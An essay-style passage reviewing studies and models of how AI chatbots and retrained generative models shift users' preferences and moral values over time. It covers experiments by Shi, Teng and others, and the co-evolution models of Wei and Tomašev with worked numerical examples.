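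The random assignment supports the conclusion that personalisation made little difference to closeness, but it can't show that the AI caused the rise, because everyone in the study used an AI. Five days of thinking about one's relationships or answering the same questionnaire might have had some of the same effects.

Personalisation did matter for some outcomes. After the first session, people in both personalised groups were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice. Memory can't explain this, because the chatbots had nothing to remember yet, but those chatbots also had different instructions. Over the week, people became less comfortable asking others for advice, except that the questionnaire group stayed about as comfortable asking friends and experts. The number of personal details in people's messages grew fastest with the chatbot that remembered them, but those users didn't describe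 their conversations as more revealing than the other groups did.

In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), participants said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a stranger, and were then randomly assigned to a five-minute text conversation with one or the other. Afterwards, 70.1 per cent of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5 per cent of those who had talked to a person.

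The group sizes Shi and colleagues report imply that about 68 per cent of the first group and 62 per cent of the second preferred the AI to begin with. The AI group therefore moved by 2 points and the human group by 17. Most of the difference arose because talking to a stranger made people more willing to talk to strangers, not because the AI won people over.

The participants' beliefs changed too. People who talked to a stranger found the stranger much less judgemental than they had expected, and people who talked to an AI found it more supportive. The experiment can't rule out the explanation Stigler and Becker would give, that participants had wanted sympathy without judgement all along and had learned where to get it.

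Shi and colleagues also ran a 28-day trial with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT every day. Their preferences shifted towards AI and away from people, but only when the conversations became personal. This makes it less likely that the shift is a passing reaction to one pleasant chat. But the last survey came at the end of the 28 days, so it can't show whether the shift would outlast the daily conversations.

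The most direct evidence on lasting effects is a small experiment by Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*. They asked 53 people to rate how immoral various acts were, from 1 to 9, and then to discuss some of them with a chatbot instructed to argue ratings above 5 down and ratings below 5 up. Another chatbot talked about something else. Forty-seven came back about two weeks later.

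| Average rating | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot argued for a stricter view (26 people) | 3.2 | 4.4 | 4.7 |
| Chatbot argued for a more lenient view (47 people) | 7.5 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| Neutral chatbot (47 people) | 5.6 | 5.5 | 5.4 |

The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, but extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway when people rate again. Suppose the average rating is 6, and a second rating normally keeps 80 per cent of the first one's distance from that average. Without any persuasion, a rating of 3.2 would rise to about 3.8 and a rating of 7.5 would fall to 7.2, roughly half of the immediate change in each case. The neutral condition doesn't reveal this drift because its average mixes high and low ratings. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation. A chatbot that pushed some ratings away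 from the middle would be a more convincing test.

The ratings may also have changed without a change in people's values. Their views on how severely to punish the same acts barely changed, and nobody had to act on their ratings.

Writing with an AI can have similar effects. Tomašev and colleagues cite a 2023 randomised experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues in which writing with an opinionated language model shifted people's views on a policy issue. Teng and colleagues cite more recent work in which biased writing assistants shifted attitudes even though users knew about the bias in advance. The longest follow-up comes from a 2024 study by Thomas Costello and colleagues, which found that short conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20 per cent on average, and that the effect lasted at least two months. However, that study measured beliefs, and a person's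 beliefs may change without any change in her preferences.

A stronger test of lasting preferences would use the design of the phone experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song. Researchers would give a random group an assistant for a month, take it away, and some weeks later offer everyone the same real choice with the same information.

### A model and its users moving together

The experiments follow each person for a few weeks while the AI stays the same. In practice, developers retrain their models, partly on outputs that users liked. Wei, Xie and colleagues study the effects of this retraining when the outputs also change what users like, in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026).

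In each round of their model, an AI generates many items and users pick their favourites, with probabilities given by the logit formula. Developers train the next version on a mixture of the chosen items and a fixed set of reference data, such as real photographs. Users' preferences then move a little towards the new version's average output. If users choose from a very large number of candidates, the share of item x in the output changes according to

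p_{t+1}(x) = (1 − g) × p_ref(x) + g × p_t(x) × exp(τ r_t(x)) ÷ A_t

θ_{t+1} = (1 − κ)θ_t + κ × (average features of the new output).

Here g is the share of training data that the AI generated, p_ref is the mix in the reference data, and r_t(x) is how well x fits the users' current preferences θ_t. The number τ measures how sharply users choose, and κ is how fast their preferences change. A_t is the average of exp(τ r_t) over the current output, and it makes the shares add up to 1.

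Suppose an AI starts by making half cello clips and half gaming clips, and users like the cello clips better by 0.1. Let τ be 1 and κ be 0.1. With no reference data, cello clips make up 79 per cent of the output after 10 rounds and more than 99 per cent after 20, and users end up caring only about cello clips. If users had started out liking the gaming clips better by 0.1, gaming clips would have come to dominate instead.

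Wei and colleagues prove that without reference data, each item can take over in this way if it starts with a large enough advantage and no other item has the same features. The collapse happens because each round selects from what the previous one left. Even if users' preferences in the example stayed fixed, cello clips would reach 88 per cent after 20 rounds and eventually 100. Changing preferences speed up the collapse and leave users with no wish for the lost variety.

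Reference data can prevent the collapse. Suppose half of the reference clips are of each kind.

| Share of training data generated by the AI (g) | Cello clips in the long run |
|---|---|
| 100% | 100% |
| 90% | 91% |
| 50% | 50% |

In this example the tipping point is g = 1/(1 + τ/2), or two-thirds. If g is lower, the output returns to an even mix from any starting mix, but if g is higher, whichever kind of clip users slightly prefer at the start ends up with the larger share.

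The general theorem is much more conservative, guaranteeing a single stable outcome only if g × (L_p + 2L_w) is below 1, where L_p and L_w are upper limits on how strongly the output reacts to changes in itself and in users' preferences. This requires g to be below 0.3 per cent when τ = 1, and below one part in ten billion when τ = 5, the value Wei and colleagues use in their main experiments.

Their experiments remained stable well beyond that limit. They repeatedly retrained an image generator on ten kinds of picture, with a simulated user who at first liked only aeroplanes. Without reference data, aeroplanes rose from about 10 per cent of the output to over 95 per cent in 20 rounds. When 90 per cent of the training data were real images, divided equally among the ten kinds, each kind stayed close to an equal share of the output. The simulated user was the formula for θ, so the experiments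 show what would follow if preferences changed this way, but not whether people's preferences do.

Whoever picks the reference data also decides where the system settles. Wei and colleagues treat this as useful and give a method for choosing the cheapest data that keeps rare kinds of pictures above a set share. But the choice also determines where users' preferences settle, so the developer is choosing what people will come to like.

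### Friends, shocks and slow institutions

A population's values may also become less varied because people influence one another. Tomašev and colleagues' population model includes a pull towards friends' values, with strength s, as well as the pulls of experience (w) and the assistant (α).

Suppose there are two communities, and the values that work best are +1 in one and −1 in the other. Each person has one friend, in the other community. If conditions stay the same, people's values come to rest at

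+w/(w + 2s) in one community and −w/(w + 2s) in the other.

Without social influence, people reach the values that suit their own community. If w and s are both 0.05, the defaults in the simulations, people get only a third of the way there. As s grows, both communities' values approach 0, which suits neither.

The assistant's strength, α, doesn't appear in this result because once people's values stop moving, the assistant's estimate catches up with them and no longer pulls them. So personal assistants of this kind don't cause the collapse. But Tomašev and colleagues find that an assistant that pulls everyone towards one set of values chosen by its developer can make communities more alike, even when friends have little influence.

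Personal assistants matter more when conditions change suddenly. Suppose a shock moves the best values some distance away, w is 0.05, and each assistant closes 10 per cent of the gap between its estimate and the person's values at every step. If we ignore friends, this much of the distance remains after 120 steps:

| Strength of the assistant (α) | Distance remaining |
|---|---|
| 0 (no assistant) | 0.2% |
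| 0.1 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 37% |

In a similar simulation, Tomašev and colleagues describe strongly aligned populations as trapped. In these equations, everyone in such a population eventually adjusts to the first shock, though slowly, as long as experience has some influence, the assistant keeps updating and nothing else changes. A second shock might well arrive before then.

The delay can also spread to institutions. In one extension of the model, outside forces such as new technology move the best values steadily, but laws and customs pull them back towards what people currently think. If that pull is as strong as w, values and institutions move half as fast as the outside forces when there are no assistants, and a third as fast as those forces when there are assistants and α equals their rate of updating. Tomašev and colleagues call this double stagnation. Whether it is harmful depends on whether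 the change would have been good.

The values of α and κ in these simulations are assumed, and the experiments on people don't provide better estimates. To estimate α, researchers would need to know how strongly an assistant that follows someone's past values holds her to them. Teng's chatbot was instead instructed to argue against each person's rating. Researchers would also have to measure her values separately from her mistakes, which, by Armstrong and Mindermann's result, they can't do from her behaviour alone.
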